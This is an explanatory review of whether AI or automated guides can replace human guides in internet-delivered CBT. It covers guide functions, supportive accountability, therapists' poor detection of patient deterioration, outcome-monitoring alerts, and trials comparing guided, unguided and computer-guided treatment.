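# Replacing the human guide in digital mental-health treatment: monitoring distress and engagement, and the oversight that remains

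## What does a human guide do in a digital treatment?

A digital mental-health treatment delivers psychological therapy through a website or an app. Much of the research concerns internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT), a course of online lessons and exercises that teaches patients to change the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going. *Therapists' experiences with providing guided internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy* (Børtveit, Nordgreen and Nordahl-Hansen, 2023) describes a fairly typical Norwegian programme for mild and moderate depression. Its eight modules take about 14 weeks and cover topics such as choosing activities, handling negative thoughts, sleeping better and preparing for relapse. The patient reads the material and does the exercises alone. After each module a therapist sends written feedback through a secure message system, with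 more contact, for instance by phone, when a patient needs it.

The guide is the person who supports a patient through a digital treatment, and need not be a therapist. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies and found that the guides were peers, health professionals, trained coaches and members of the research team. Most had no professional training in what the treatment taught. A treatment is called guided if a guide is in regular contact with the patient, and unguided otherwise, even if it sends automatic reminders. Guided treatments tend to lose fewer patients, but they need trained staff, and developers have begun to build AI guides, which are software that does some or all of the guide's work. An AI guide usually runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text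 and can hold a conversation.

How far an AI guide can replace a human one depends on what the human guide is for, and people in the field differ on that. In *Co-designing Finding My Way-Advanced+* (2026), a study of a programme for women with metastatic breast cancer, clinicians from outside psychology wanted guidance mainly to protect patients from distress, while patients and the psychologists who work with them wanted help using the programme.

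### Seven functions

The most visible part of the guide's work is instructing the patient and checking that the patient has understood. In guided self-help, the patient has the material before any contact with the guide. *A guide for self-help guides* (2024) describes the guide's job as helping the patient understand the material, fit it to their own circumstances and solve the problems that come up. For example, a patient asked to write down negative thoughts may write down events instead ("argued with my sister"), and the guide has to notice this and explain the difference. People seldom say they have misunderstood. Therapists in *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Cancer Patients Delivered via Internet* (2017), who worked in writing, sometimes discovered this only later. One remedy is to ask for a summary of each instruction before moving on, as deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues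 (2025) had their AI guide do in *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma*.

A guide also watches for non-verbal signs of distress, which can come through a patient's face, voice, posture, silence or bodily signals. For example, a patient may agree to go on describing a car crash while her quickening breath and grip on the chair suggest that she is distressed.

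The guide also needs to monitor engagement, which means doing the treatment as intended. This takes mental effort as well as logging in, so a patient who clicks through every page but practises nothing has low engagement despite a perfect log-in record. Even someone in the same room may not be able to see that effort. For example, a trauma treatment called the imagery-competing task intervention asks people to call up an intrusive memory and then play Tetris while rotating the blocks in their mind. In *Using a Novel Gameplay Intervention to Target Intrusive Memories After Work-Related Trauma* (2024), participants had to rate for themselves how well they had followed the rotation instructions.

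When a patient becomes distressed during a task, the guide has to respond immediately. The guide may slow down, stop the task, or ground the patient, for example by asking them to feel their feet on the floor and name what they can see in the room.

Between sessions, the guide monitors patients by gathering and interpreting signs of distress, risk or disengagement. For example, a patient's weekly depression score may rise for a month while her messages stay cheerful, and the guide has to interpret the two together. Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms beyond what measurement error explains. Any monitor, human or software, can miss true cases or flag false ones. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Even when both are high, most alerts can be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating and a detector has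 a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 patients who are not deteriorating, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true cases, is about 30%.

Escalation means passing a case to a person or service that can do more than the guide can. If, on a Friday afternoon, a patient ticks a questionnaire item about being better off dead, the guide must decide whether to phone, whom else to tell, and whether the case can wait until Monday.

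Last, somebody has to be answerable for the patient. If a patient is hospitalized after two weeks of worsening answers that nobody followed up, the clinic will want to know who was responsible and what that person did. When software takes on part of the guide's work, a service can keep people responsible in at least two ways. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output or decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while people review flagged cases, samples and overall performance.

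### The channel decides what a guide can notice

A guide who meets someone in person has the most cues to work with. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) describes which cues are lost in other media. The telephone removes the face and body but keeps the tone and rhythm of the voice. Instant messaging leaves little except the content of the words, and with email or text messages the two people are no longer present at the same time.

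Video shows a therapist more than the telephone does but less than meeting in person, and therapists who have moved to it complain about how much they can't see. In *Accessing care* (2025), 12 of the 13 counselling-centre therapists interviewed raised the restricted view. One usually saw clients from the chin up, often with a lag, and estimated seeing "maybe 10% of what's happening". A youth worker in *Experiences of Remote Provision across a Voluntary Sector Organisation* (2023) described clients who could say everything was great while picking at their nails off screen. A user of the same organisation's remote service found it no help because the worker "couldn't tell when I was upset". These are impressions, and neither study counted the signs that workers missed. A guide on video can still see part of the client and hear them. In *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing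 task intervention* (2023), a psychologist or research assistant stayed on a video call throughout the first session of the Tetris treatment, which lasted about an hour.

The typical iCBT therapist works from a patient's written exercises, messages, questionnaire scores and log-in record rather than an hour with the patient. Therapists in *Experiences from implementation of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for insomnia* (2020) found that not meeting patients made it hard to pick up non-verbal signals and to assess the suicidal thoughts that some patients reported in the weekly questionnaire. Børtveit and colleagues note the same unease in earlier research, where therapists felt they had less control over risk.

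Writing also gives guides time to think about a reply, which the insomnia therapists liked. In laboratory research that Mohr and colleagues review, people disclosed more about themselves and asked more personal questions in text than face to face, but they also took more care over how they came across. Mohr and colleagues expect patients to write messages that will please the coach. A text guide may therefore learn more of what patients are willing to tell, but notice less of what they would otherwise reveal by accident.

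An AI guide therefore replaces different things in different treatments. A text chatbot that takes over from a human on video calls has no access to the patient's face or voice unless sensors supply something in their place. If the human only ever read messages, scores and log-ins, the chatbot can have exactly the same material, and the two can be compared on how well they interpret it and what they do next.

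### What iCBT therapists write

Text guidance leaves a complete record of what the therapist told the patient, and several research groups have coded such records. Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues (2025), in *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, analysed all 1,055 messages that six therapists sent to 62 patients during a ten-week Swedish treatment for depressive symptoms. The therapists tailored the treatment by choosing each patient's modules from a set of 15. They were psychology students in their final term, supervised weekly by licensed psychologists. They sent feedback every week, replied to patients' messages within 24 hours, and sent two reminders to patients who did no exercises. After that they stopped trying to contact the patient, who still received emails about questionnaires and new modules.

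The coders found 5,858 separate behaviours in the therapists' messages. Nearly half were either administration and explanations of how the treatment worked (25.6%) or prompts for the patient to do something (20.5%). Friendly interest in the patient's life, which the researchers call alliance bolstering, made up 13.9%, feedback and guidance 13.6%, and praise for work done 9.7%. Expressions of empathy made up only 4.1%, and teaching about psychology 3.4%.

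Much of that looks easy to automate, but the counts are a poor measure of monitoring because a therapist who reads a questionnaire and sees nothing wrong leaves no trace in the messages. The coding scheme included a category for unmanaged risk, such as mentioning a rise in suicidal thoughts without phoning the patient. The coders found no instances of it, but this is less reassuring because the trial had excluded people at risk of suicide. They did find 23 cases in which a therapist missed a scheduled message without warning.

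The mix of guide behaviours varies between treatments. Gasslander, Sundström and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, coded 1,240 messages from nine therapists to 95 patients. Alliance bolstering made up 38% of the therapists' behaviours, praise for completed tasks 27%, administration 15% and prompting only 9%. Definitions explain part of the difference between treatments, because this study's alliance category also included specific advice and suggestions. Eighteen of the 95 patients never wrote. Of the other patients' statements, 59% were not questions, 20% were questions about technical trouble and 13% were requests for help with understanding or applying the material, so a guide who waited for questions would hear more about technical trouble than about the exercises.

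Neither study establishes which messages a service should send. Aminoff and colleagues found that patients who received more praise improved more (a correlation of −0.33 with change in depression scores, among the 42 who completed the final questionnaires), but patients who are improving also do more that a therapist can praise. They also linked an unsupportive tone to negative effects of treatment, but this finding rests on two remarks in the entire correspondence. Gasslander and colleagues found no association between any type of message and change in depression or pain interference. However, patients whose therapists devoted more of their writing to alliance bolstering completed more modules (0.64), and those who got a larger share of prompts completed fewer (−0.58), presumably because therapists prompt patients who have stalled.

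### What patients say the guide was for

Patients give the same messages much more weight than one would expect from the tallies. Seittu, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *Therapists’ Role in Patient Adherence to Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, interviewed 89 people who had recently been through one of nine guided programmes at Helsinki University Hospital. The programmes last about 8 to 12 weeks, starting with a phone call and continuing in writing. The therapist arranges further calls or texts if a patient makes little progress or shows self-destructive behaviour. Nearly all the interviewees wanted more contact than they got.

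The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes under three headings. The first heading was autonomy, where the therapist gave patients the confidence to work alone and adapted the tasks to them. A 20-year-old with depression, who found eating and showering hard, needed somebody to scale down exercises designed for someone able to cook. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder could do her exposure exercises, in which patients face what they fear, only because the therapist "was there in the background". The second heading was the relationship, including a sense of shared responsibility. The 20-year-old felt "compelled to log in a bit for the sake of the other person". The third was help with emotions, which patients felt they received when a reply showed that the therapist had read and taken in what they wrote.

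Several patients also described monitoring, though they did not call it that. A 60-year-old with an anxiety disorder thought someone should always be keeping an eye on the patient, because a person working alone may not realise that their condition has changed.

Seittu and colleagues' interviews do not fully support their conclusion that automated programmes cannot supply presence, validation or emotional connection. Every patient had had a therapist, so remarks about what an unguided programme would lack were guesses, and the volunteers may have been unusually well motivated. The interviews took place in spring 2022, before chatbots built on large language models were in general use. They also contain some contrary evidence. One woman with depression said her human therapist's encouraging messages read like "copy-paste responses", and the researchers acknowledge that an automatic message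 can make a patient feel supported if it seems authentic.

### Supportive accountability

Researchers in this field usually explain why people log in for the sake of a person they have never met with a model that Mohr and colleagues called supportive accountability. They define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify what one has done or failed to do. In this model, people persist with a digital treatment partly because they expect to account for themselves to someone they trust.

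The model requires social presence, meaning "the presence of another human being", even if only by email. The patient must know what the coach expects and agree to it beforehand, since people who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to make excuses. The expectations should concern process, such as completing a thought record, because holding people to outcomes like a lower depression score tends to reduce adherence and add to distress. The coach must monitor what the patient does and, with patients at risk, also watch for deterioration and suicidal thinking. The coach also needs legitimacy, which means the patient must see the coach as someone with expertise who means well and offers something in return. An emotional bond strengthens all of this. Without legitimacy, the effect can reverse, because people who feel controlled push back. Highly motivated patients may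 need no coach at all, and support that continues after a patient is managing well may do harm.

Taken literally, the model rules out an AI guide, since a chatbot is not another human being. In *More than a chatbot*, Baumel (2025) divides a digital treatment into five components, one of which is a "Supporter" who gives technical help, encouragement and clinical guidance. Contrary to the model, he argues that AI can simulate this role in remote conversation, including supportive accountability. His paper describes what should be possible and reports no trial.

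Some older findings slightly support his view. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* (2014) tested phone coaching designed around the model. The coaching did not significantly raise people's sense of accountability, and those without a coach already felt moderately accountable. The researchers suggest that weekly self-monitoring, tailored feedback and a human tone, or simply being in a study, may have been enough to make people feel accountable. They also warn that the comparison may have missed a real difference because so many participants dropped out. In *Engagement, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of the Self-Care and Coach-Supported Versions* (2024), by contrast, the researchers doubt that an algorithm can fully reproduce the feeling of being cared for and respected, though they cite early evidence that people do form bonds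 with virtual coaches.

The disagreement is about which part of the model produces the benefit. Software can set expectations, record what the patient does and comment on it promptly. If those functions are what help, an AI guide could supply most of the benefit. But if patients log in because a particular person will know whether they did and will have an opinion about it, a patient who understands that nobody is reading has lost that reason, however warm the messages are. Research on the model has not separated these two explanations. Mohr and colleagues said in 2011 that its components were untested in clinical treatments. Of the 22 studies in Kwok and colleagues' review that explicitly used the model, 21 built in some form of accountability, but 14 did not mention any way of encouraging a bond and only four proposed how trust would develop. Few asked participants whether they saw their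 supporter as trustworthy or knowledgeable.

### What each function requires

Accountability to a guide bears mostly on engagement. The other functions depend more directly on what information reaches the guide, and how fast.

| Function | Information it needs | Guide in the room or on video | iCBT therapist working in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing and checking understanding | The patient's own account of the task and their attempts at it | Asks on the spot and can watch the attempt | Reads finished exercises and messages, often days later |
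| Watching for non-verbal distress | Face, voice, posture, silence, bodily signals | Has most of it in the room, part of it on video | Has none of it |
| Tracking engagement | Whether the patient does the task, and with how much effort | Sees the task under way but must ask about mental effort | Has log-ins, completed modules and the content of exercises |
| Responding in the session | Distress as it happens, and the patient's reaction to the response | Can act within seconds | Shares no session with the patient; replies within about a day |
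| Following symptoms between sessions | Repeated scores, and knowledge of how much they normally vary | Has questionnaires, if the service uses them, and the next conversation | Has weekly questionnaires and messages |
| Deciding when to escalate | Severity and immediacy of the risk, the patient's whereabouts, who is available to help | Can question the patient at once and stay with them | Has a questionnaire answer or a message, and must phone to learn more |
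| Being answerable for the patient | A record of what the guide knew and did, and a person with the authority to act | Has session notes and memory | Has the full correspondence |

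## How well do human guides notice distress and decline?

Research on how well people monitor patients comes mostly from ordinary face-to-face psychotherapy, not from treatments guided in writing. Lambert, in *Presidential address* (2007), estimates that perhaps 5% to 10% of patients in clinical trials get worse, and *A guide for self-help guides* gives 6% for psychological treatments including guided cognitive behavioural therapy. At 6%, a guide with 50 patients should expect about three to deteriorate, and has to distinguish them from patients who are improving slowly, not changing or having a bad week.

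### Predicting who will end up worse

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested whether therapists can recognize and predict decline in their patients. At the end of every session for three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced, recorded whether they expected the patient to finish treatment worse off than at the start, and whether the patient was worse that day than at the start. The therapists knew the purpose of the study, which questionnaire would be used to measure deterioration and which scores would count as deterioration. They also knew that about 8% of patients were likely to deteriorate.

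Lambert (2016) reports in *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* that therapists made predictions for 550 patients and expected three to deteriorate. One of the three did, and so did 39 patients whom the therapists had not named. A trainee made the one correct prediction of deterioration.

An algorithm that used only the patients' questionnaire scores flagged 77% of the deteriorating patients in the same three weeks, along with many who did not deteriorate. Hannan and colleagues report that it identified 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the same questionnaire defined deterioration, so by the last session the algorithm had nearly all the information that determined the outcome. Lambert concedes this and would have preferred several outcome measures from different sources.

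The therapists had low sensitivity, catching only one in 40 cases of deterioration. They were wrong about 41 of the 550 patients, which gives an overall accuracy of about 93%, compared with about 80% for the algorithm in Lambert's studies. But predicting that nobody will deteriorate is also right more than 90% of the time.

The therapists judged their patients' present state better than they predicted the outcome, so part of the failure was in their expectations. They correctly recognised that 16 patients were worse than at the start, but did not expect them to finish that way. Lambert notes that their predictions would have improved markedly if they had taken the current decline as a warning. Therapists may assume that patients often get worse before they get better, which Lambert's later article says is rare. Lambert also reports that therapists estimate that about 85% of their patients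 improve, when only about a third do in routine care.

Clinicians do better when the outcome is common. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction*, clinicians treated patients for self-injury without suicidal intent, partly through written messages, and predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 67% for a machine-learning model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half the patients stopped, so predicting that everyone would stop would have been right 49% of the time. The researchers found no sign that confident clinicians were more accurate, or that accuracy improved as clinicians treated more patients.

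### What therapists write down

Noticing a decline that has already happened should be easier than forecasting one. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) searched case notes from a large American university counselling centre for evidence that therapists had noticed when patients got worse. Patients filled in a questionnaire before each session, but therapists often scored it only after the session, and the centre had no warning system.

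The researchers found 70 sessions in which a patient scored at least 14 points worse than at intake, which is more than measurement error explains. All 70 fell within the first ten sessions and involved the therapist who had seen the patient at intake. In 15 of the 70 session notes (21%), the therapist recorded that the patient was worse or had reported being worse. In six others the therapist gave the questionnaire score without comment, in six recorded no change, and in two recorded an improvement. The other 41 notes did not mention progress.

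It may be unreasonable to expect a therapist with a full caseload to remember how a patient was five sessions ago, so the researchers looked at the most obvious cases, in which a patient's score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session. Of the 41 notes on these cases, 13 (32%) recorded a decline.

These counts probably understate what therapists noticed, since a therapist can see that a patient is worse and not write it down. The questionnaire also covers the past week, so a patient may report a terrible week but seem composed in the session. The score is an imperfect measure of decline, too. In *Deterioration in mental health*, patients described getting worse as an overwhelming sense of depletion, which a list of symptoms may not capture. Still, it is hard to believe that most therapists noticed a 30-point worsening and decided it wasn't worth recording.

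Twenty-one of the original 70 notes suggested that the therapist knew, or could have known, about the decline. Only one of these mentioned exploring it with the patient, five described carrying on as before, and seven described the session without any decision about treatment. When Hatfield and colleagues surveyed psychologists elsewhere, 11 of the 36 who gave usable answers said they would discuss a decline with the patient. Nearly all of the 36 said they would recognize a decline from worsening symptoms, but only four mentioned using a rating scale to detect it.

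### Routine outcome monitoring

Hannan and colleagues' algorithm comes from routine outcome monitoring, in which patients answer the same questionnaire throughout treatment and the therapist sees the results. One of the most studied versions uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45. Its 45 questions cover symptoms, relationships, work or study, and satisfaction with life, and take five to ten minutes to answer. Higher scores mean more distress.

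In the system Lambert describes, the patient fills in the questionnaire before each session, and software compares the total with an expected recovery curve, which is the typical course of earlier patients who started with a similar score. Researchers produced the curves by sorting 11,492 patients into 50 bands according to their first score and modelling how scores in each band changed from session to session. A patient whose score is among the worst 15% for their band and that point in treatment triggers a yellow warning to the therapist, and one among the worst 10% triggers a red warning. Otherwise the therapist gets a green message to carry on. In this field, patients who trigger either warning are called "not on track".

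Suppose a patient starts with a score of 80, and similar patients usually score about 70 by the fifth session. If she scores 90 at that session, she is only 10 points worse than when she started, which could be measurement error. But she is 20 points worse than expected, so the therapist is likely to get a warning before she has reliably deteriorated.

In Lambert's studies, the warnings typically flagged about 88% of the patients who ended treatment deteriorated (sensitivity), but only about 20% of flagged patients ended treatment that way (positive predictive value). Many of the others still needed attention, because flagged patients whose therapists received no warning ended treatment slightly worse off, on average, than they began. A patient who never triggers a warning is very unlikely to deteriorate.

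In digital treatment, too, a forecast can be useful without being very accurate. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* examined an algorithm that had already helped a service adapt iCBT for insomnia when a patient's treatment was likely to fail. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers propose 67% as a provisional minimum for future systems. The therapists in Hannan and colleagues' study scored 51% on the same measure, though they were predicting deterioration, which is rarer than treatment failure.

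### Do the warnings help patients?

Lambert combined five early controlled studies and found that 20% of flagged patients deteriorated when their therapists received no warning, compared with 15% when therapists were warned. The rate fell to 8% when therapists also used a decision tree and extra questionnaires to work out what was going wrong. But Lambert helped to develop the system, and four of the five studies took place in the same clinic.

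Larger reviews have found smaller effects from progress feedback. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average, a small effect, and by 0.17 among patients who were not on track. Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems*, included only randomised trials and found a similar overall effect of 0.14. Their estimate for patients who were not on track was higher, at 0.29, but it came from 13 studies and had a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.46.

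Feedback's effect on deterioration is uncertain. De Jong and colleagues had figures from 26 studies, in which 5.4% of patients deteriorated without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Even if the difference is real, a service would have to monitor about 125 patients to prevent one case of deterioration. Feedback had a clearer effect on dropout, which was 24.5% without it and 20.9% with it.

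The benefit of feedback seems to depend a good deal on what the therapist receives. For patients who were not on track, de Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 when the system included support tools, 0.12 when it only compared scores with an expected curve, and 0.04 when it only displayed the scores. Some of the overall benefit may come from patients getting used to the questionnaire or wanting to please the therapist. The effect was 0.19 in studies that measured the outcome with the same questionnaire used for feedback, and 0.08 in studies that used a different one.

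Reliable warnings help less than we would expect if therapists' only problem were failing to notice, partly because many therapists disregard the warnings. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) cites trials in which up to half the clinicians did not use the feedback in their decisions, and one in which a third never opened a report. It also cites evidence that a warning can demoralise clinicians who get no advice on how to respond.

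Hardly any of this research involved guides who work in text. Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, pooled nine randomised trials in which patients reported symptoms remotely to inform their care. They found small benefits for symptoms but judged the evidence limited. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with a company, Recovery Cat. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* was a more direct test but recruited too few participants. Its researchers had developed an algorithm to flag teenagers at risk of a poor outcome from their first three weeks of data. Warnings might add less in iCBT because the therapist already sees the weekly scores, or more because the therapist has little other information.

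### Suicide risk and what patients hide

Suicidal behaviour is rarer than deterioration, and Lambert points out that rare events are hard to detect by any method. If five in every 1,000 patients attempt suicide during treatment, a person or program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag four of the five, along with about 100 patients who make no attempt. The clinicians in the self-injury trial had a much easier task, so their 63% accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a suicide attempt.

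For this reason a guide usually asks about the patient's current suicidal thoughts, plans and access to means. That works only if the patient answers truthfully, and some people hide suicidal thoughts, for example because they fear being sent to hospital. Questionnaires can help a little, because some of the systems that Rognstad and colleagues reviewed alert the therapist when an answer indicates suicidal thinking. A patient who reports the thoughts on a questionnaire but cannot bring herself to raise them in conversation may therefore still get help. If a patient hides them in both, the guide has only indirect signs to go on, such as a flat voice or a cancelled appointment. A guide who misses such a case has not necessarily overlooked something, since there may have been no signs to notice.

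### Noticing distress as it happens

Very few studies have tested whether therapists correctly read non-verbal distress, either in the room or over video. Such a test would compare the therapist's minute-by-minute judgements with the patient's own ratings of distress or with bodily signals. The interviews with remote workers described earlier were not tests of this kind. In Hatfield and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 36 psychologists said they relied on their own observation of a patient's symptoms, but nobody checked how accurate those observations were.

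Some indirect evidence suggests that being in the room doesn't guarantee that a therapist will notice distress or decline. Lambert recalls 1971 research by Yalom and Lieberman in which group leaders were very poor at judging which members the group had harmed, while the members themselves were much more aware of it. Rognstad and colleagues cite studies in which therapists and patients disagreed about how well the patient was doing and how empathic the therapist was. But these were mostly judgements about a person's general condition or about the relationship, and a therapist could be bad at both and still notice that someone has started to panic.

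It is largely true that human guides are poor at noticing slow decline and that an AI guide could easily do better. But a questionnaire and a table of expected scores already did better some twenty years ago, without conversational AI. An AI guide that claims to monitor patients well should therefore outperform a human guide who has those scores on the screen, not just a therapist working from memory.

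The same studies provide much less evidence about distress during a session. Hannan and colleagues came closest by asking therapists whether the patient was worse that day. The 16 correct answers show that therapists noticed some declines, but Lambert does not report how many patients were worse at those sessions, so the proportion they noticed is unknown. The 30-point jumps in Hatfield and colleagues' study came from questionnaires that patients completed before the session began. A therapist might overlook every one of those jumps and still see at once that a patient describing an assault has stopped answering and is breathing fast, though these studies do not show that therapists reliably notice such signs.

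Guides also have more time to correct one kind of mistake than the other. A guide who overlooks a gradual decline may catch it in the following week's questionnaire, but a patient who becomes overwhelmed while recalling a trauma needs a response within minutes.

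## What changes when the human guide is removed?

Human guides overlook much of their patients' decline, which raises the question of how much patients lose without them. The most thorough answer concerns iCBT for depression. *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) analysed the individual records of 8,107 people from 39 of 42 eligible trials. Its network meta-analysis combined five trials that compared guided with unguided treatment directly and others that compared only one of them with a control group, such as a waiting list or usual care.

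### Symptoms and completion

Patients with a guide finished treatment 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, than patients without one. The plausible range for this difference was 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the advantage is probably real but small. Unguided iCBT still provided much of the benefit. Compared with usual care, guided treatment lowered scores by 1.7 points and unguided treatment by 0.9. Compared with a waiting list, the reductions were 3.3 and 2.5 points.

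Karyotaki and colleagues also found that scores fell by at least half in 48% of patients with a guide and 37% of those without. The gap depended on how depressed people were at the start. For those with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9), a guide made little or no difference. Among patients with moderate depression, 46% of those with a guide and 39% of those without improved this much, and among those with moderately severe depression the figures were 55% and 40%. A service could therefore reserve its guides for people with more severe depression, though it would still need a way to notice when a mild case became serious.

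Guides have a clearer effect on how much of the treatment people do. In the 25 trials that reported it, patients completed an average of 76% of the sessions with a guide and 54% without. The extra improvement of 0.8 points seems small given that difference, perhaps because the later sessions add little or because some of those who stop early have already got what they needed. The guide's qualifications may not matter much. The researchers found no strong evidence that results differed between lay guides, psychology students and licensed therapists, but with only 25 trials split three ways, they could easily have missed a difference.

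The advantage of having a guide does not seem to last. Eight trials measured patients six months after they entered the study, and eight measured them after a year. There was no evidence of a difference between guided and unguided treatment at either point. But after a year, even guided patients scored only 0.5 points lower than those in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. So the guide's contribution may have faded because the effect of the whole treatment faded.

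Many participants also stop responding during long follow-ups. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* (2022), guided and unguided patients did equally well 24 weeks after starting, but only 155 of the 401 participants answered the main questionnaire at that point.

Results for other conditions are broadly similar. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons and found that guided treatment did better by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect that varied little between trials. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (2025), guided and unguided versions both greatly reduced anxiety compared with a waiting list, but only the guided version also clearly improved sleep and depression.

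Comparisons between separate sets of trials are harder to trust. *New Insights and Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Health Anxiety* (2026) found improvement in nearly all studies of guided treatment and most studies of unguided treatment. But the unguided treatments ranged from a 12-week course to a single 12-minute session, so the studies differed in much more than whether there was a guide.

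### Deterioration, and the people nobody measured

Average scores can improve while some patients get worse. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, pooled individual data on 3,805 people from 13 trials of unguided iCBT for depression. In unguided treatment, 5.8% of people deteriorated, compared with 9.1% in the control groups. An unguided course is therefore probably safer than no course, at least for people like those in the trials, who were mostly recruited from the general public rather than from clinics.

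An unguided course may still be less safe than a guided one. The same researchers cite a deterioration rate of 3.6% from an earlier analysis of guided internet treatments. Taken at face value, the two rates imply one extra case of deterioration for about every 45 patients if a service removed its guides. But the rates come from different trials with different patients, so the gap may have nothing to do with the guide. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* reports a rate of 3.8% in an online service that offered several levels of guidance, with cases at every level. That service had a protocol for referring people who got worse to more intensive care.

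In the 2018 analysis, Karyotaki and colleagues found no significant link between deterioration and age, gender, education, initial severity or the number of modules completed. Initial severity can help a service decide who is likely to benefit from a guide, but it does not seem to identify the people who will get worse without one.

All these rates depend on people staying long enough to be measured. In the same 13 trials, 28% of people in unguided treatment and 22% of those in control groups did not supply a final score. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that people who left fared much like similar people who stayed. A patient who stopped logging in because she felt much worse would break that assumption, and the count would not include her decline.

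A modest amount of hidden harm among people who left unguided treatment would erase its apparent protection against deterioration. Among people who supplied a final score, 6.1% of those in unguided treatment and 9.1% of the controls had deteriorated. Assuming that the controls who left deteriorated at the same rate as those who stayed, the overall rates would be equal if one in six of the people who left unguided treatment had deteriorated. Nobody knows whether the true figure is close to that, because most of the trials did not record why people left.

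People leave for different reasons. Koelen, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Dropout and completion in iCBT for university students*, interviewed 32 students who had left or completed a guided or unguided course. Some had stopped because they felt better or had found other treatment. Others found the exercises emotionally difficult, or thought the course unsuitable for severe symptoms. Those who left before finishing the first module had started with an average PHQ-9 score of 13.9, compared with 9.2 for those who completed the course, although with so few people this difference could be chance. Log-in records don't show whether a student who stops has recovered or is struggling.

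### Human feedback against automatic feedback

Those interviews were part of a trial that varied the guidance but kept the course the same, so its results are easier to interpret than a comparison between programmes. Koelen, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, recruited 801 students at the University of Amsterdam with symptoms of anxiety or depression. The researchers randomly assigned the students to care as usual or to one of two versions of a course of seven sessions and a later booster. In the human-guided version, a counsellor spent about 30 minutes writing personal feedback on each session. In the computer-guided version, students got automatic messages meant to keep them going. The researchers did not tell students which version they had.

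Students with a human guide completed an average of 3.3 sessions, compared with 2.5 in the computer-guided version, and 26.9% finished the course, compared with 15.5%. But they did not recover any better. After treatment, the average depression score was 7.6 with a human guide, 7.9 with computer guidance and 8.0 with care as usual. Scores in the two guided versions remained close at six and 12 months.

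This is weaker evidence against human guides than it first appears. Neither version clearly outperformed care as usual, and if a course does little for its users, removing the guide cannot reduce the benefit much. The human feedback was also slow, arriving 3.9 days after the session on average, while the automatic messages came immediately. The study lost nearly half its participants to follow-up, so a large part of the outcome data consists of statistical estimates.

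Counsellors still followed up with computer-guided students who showed signs of suicide risk. Students in both versions regularly answered questions about low mood and about thoughts that they would be better off dead. Counsellors and the main researchers received an alert if a student had such thoughts on more than half the days, or on several days if the student also had frequent low mood. A counsellor then phoned the student, asked six standard questions about suicide risk and consulted a supervisor. If necessary, the counsellor called again and referred the student to another service. Across the two versions, 71 of 534 students (13.3%) triggered at least one alert and got a call. Koelen and colleagues suggest that these calls, along with reminders and replies to questions, may have made computer-guided students feel that somebody had them in mind.

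### A treatment that stirs up painful feelings

The students' course taught fairly ordinary coping skills, but a guide might matter more when the exercises are meant to be upsetting. Maroti, Ljungdahl and colleagues (2026) tested such a treatment in *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)*. Their patients were 154 Swedish adults with lasting physical symptoms, such as pain and fatigue, that doctors could not explain. Over ten weeks, patients looked for links between their symptoms and stressful events, wrote about traumas, and practised expressing feelings they usually avoided. About half got weekly written feedback from a therapist, who sent each patient 16 messages on average. The rest had only technical support and a research coordinator to contact in a crisis.

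Physical symptoms fell by 2.0 points on a 30-point scale in the guided group and by 1.0 in the unguided group. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference about twice as large, so they could not tell whether this one was real. More guided patients improved by at least three points (47% against 30%), but this result only just passed a one-sided statistical test, and the groups were nearly level ten weeks later.

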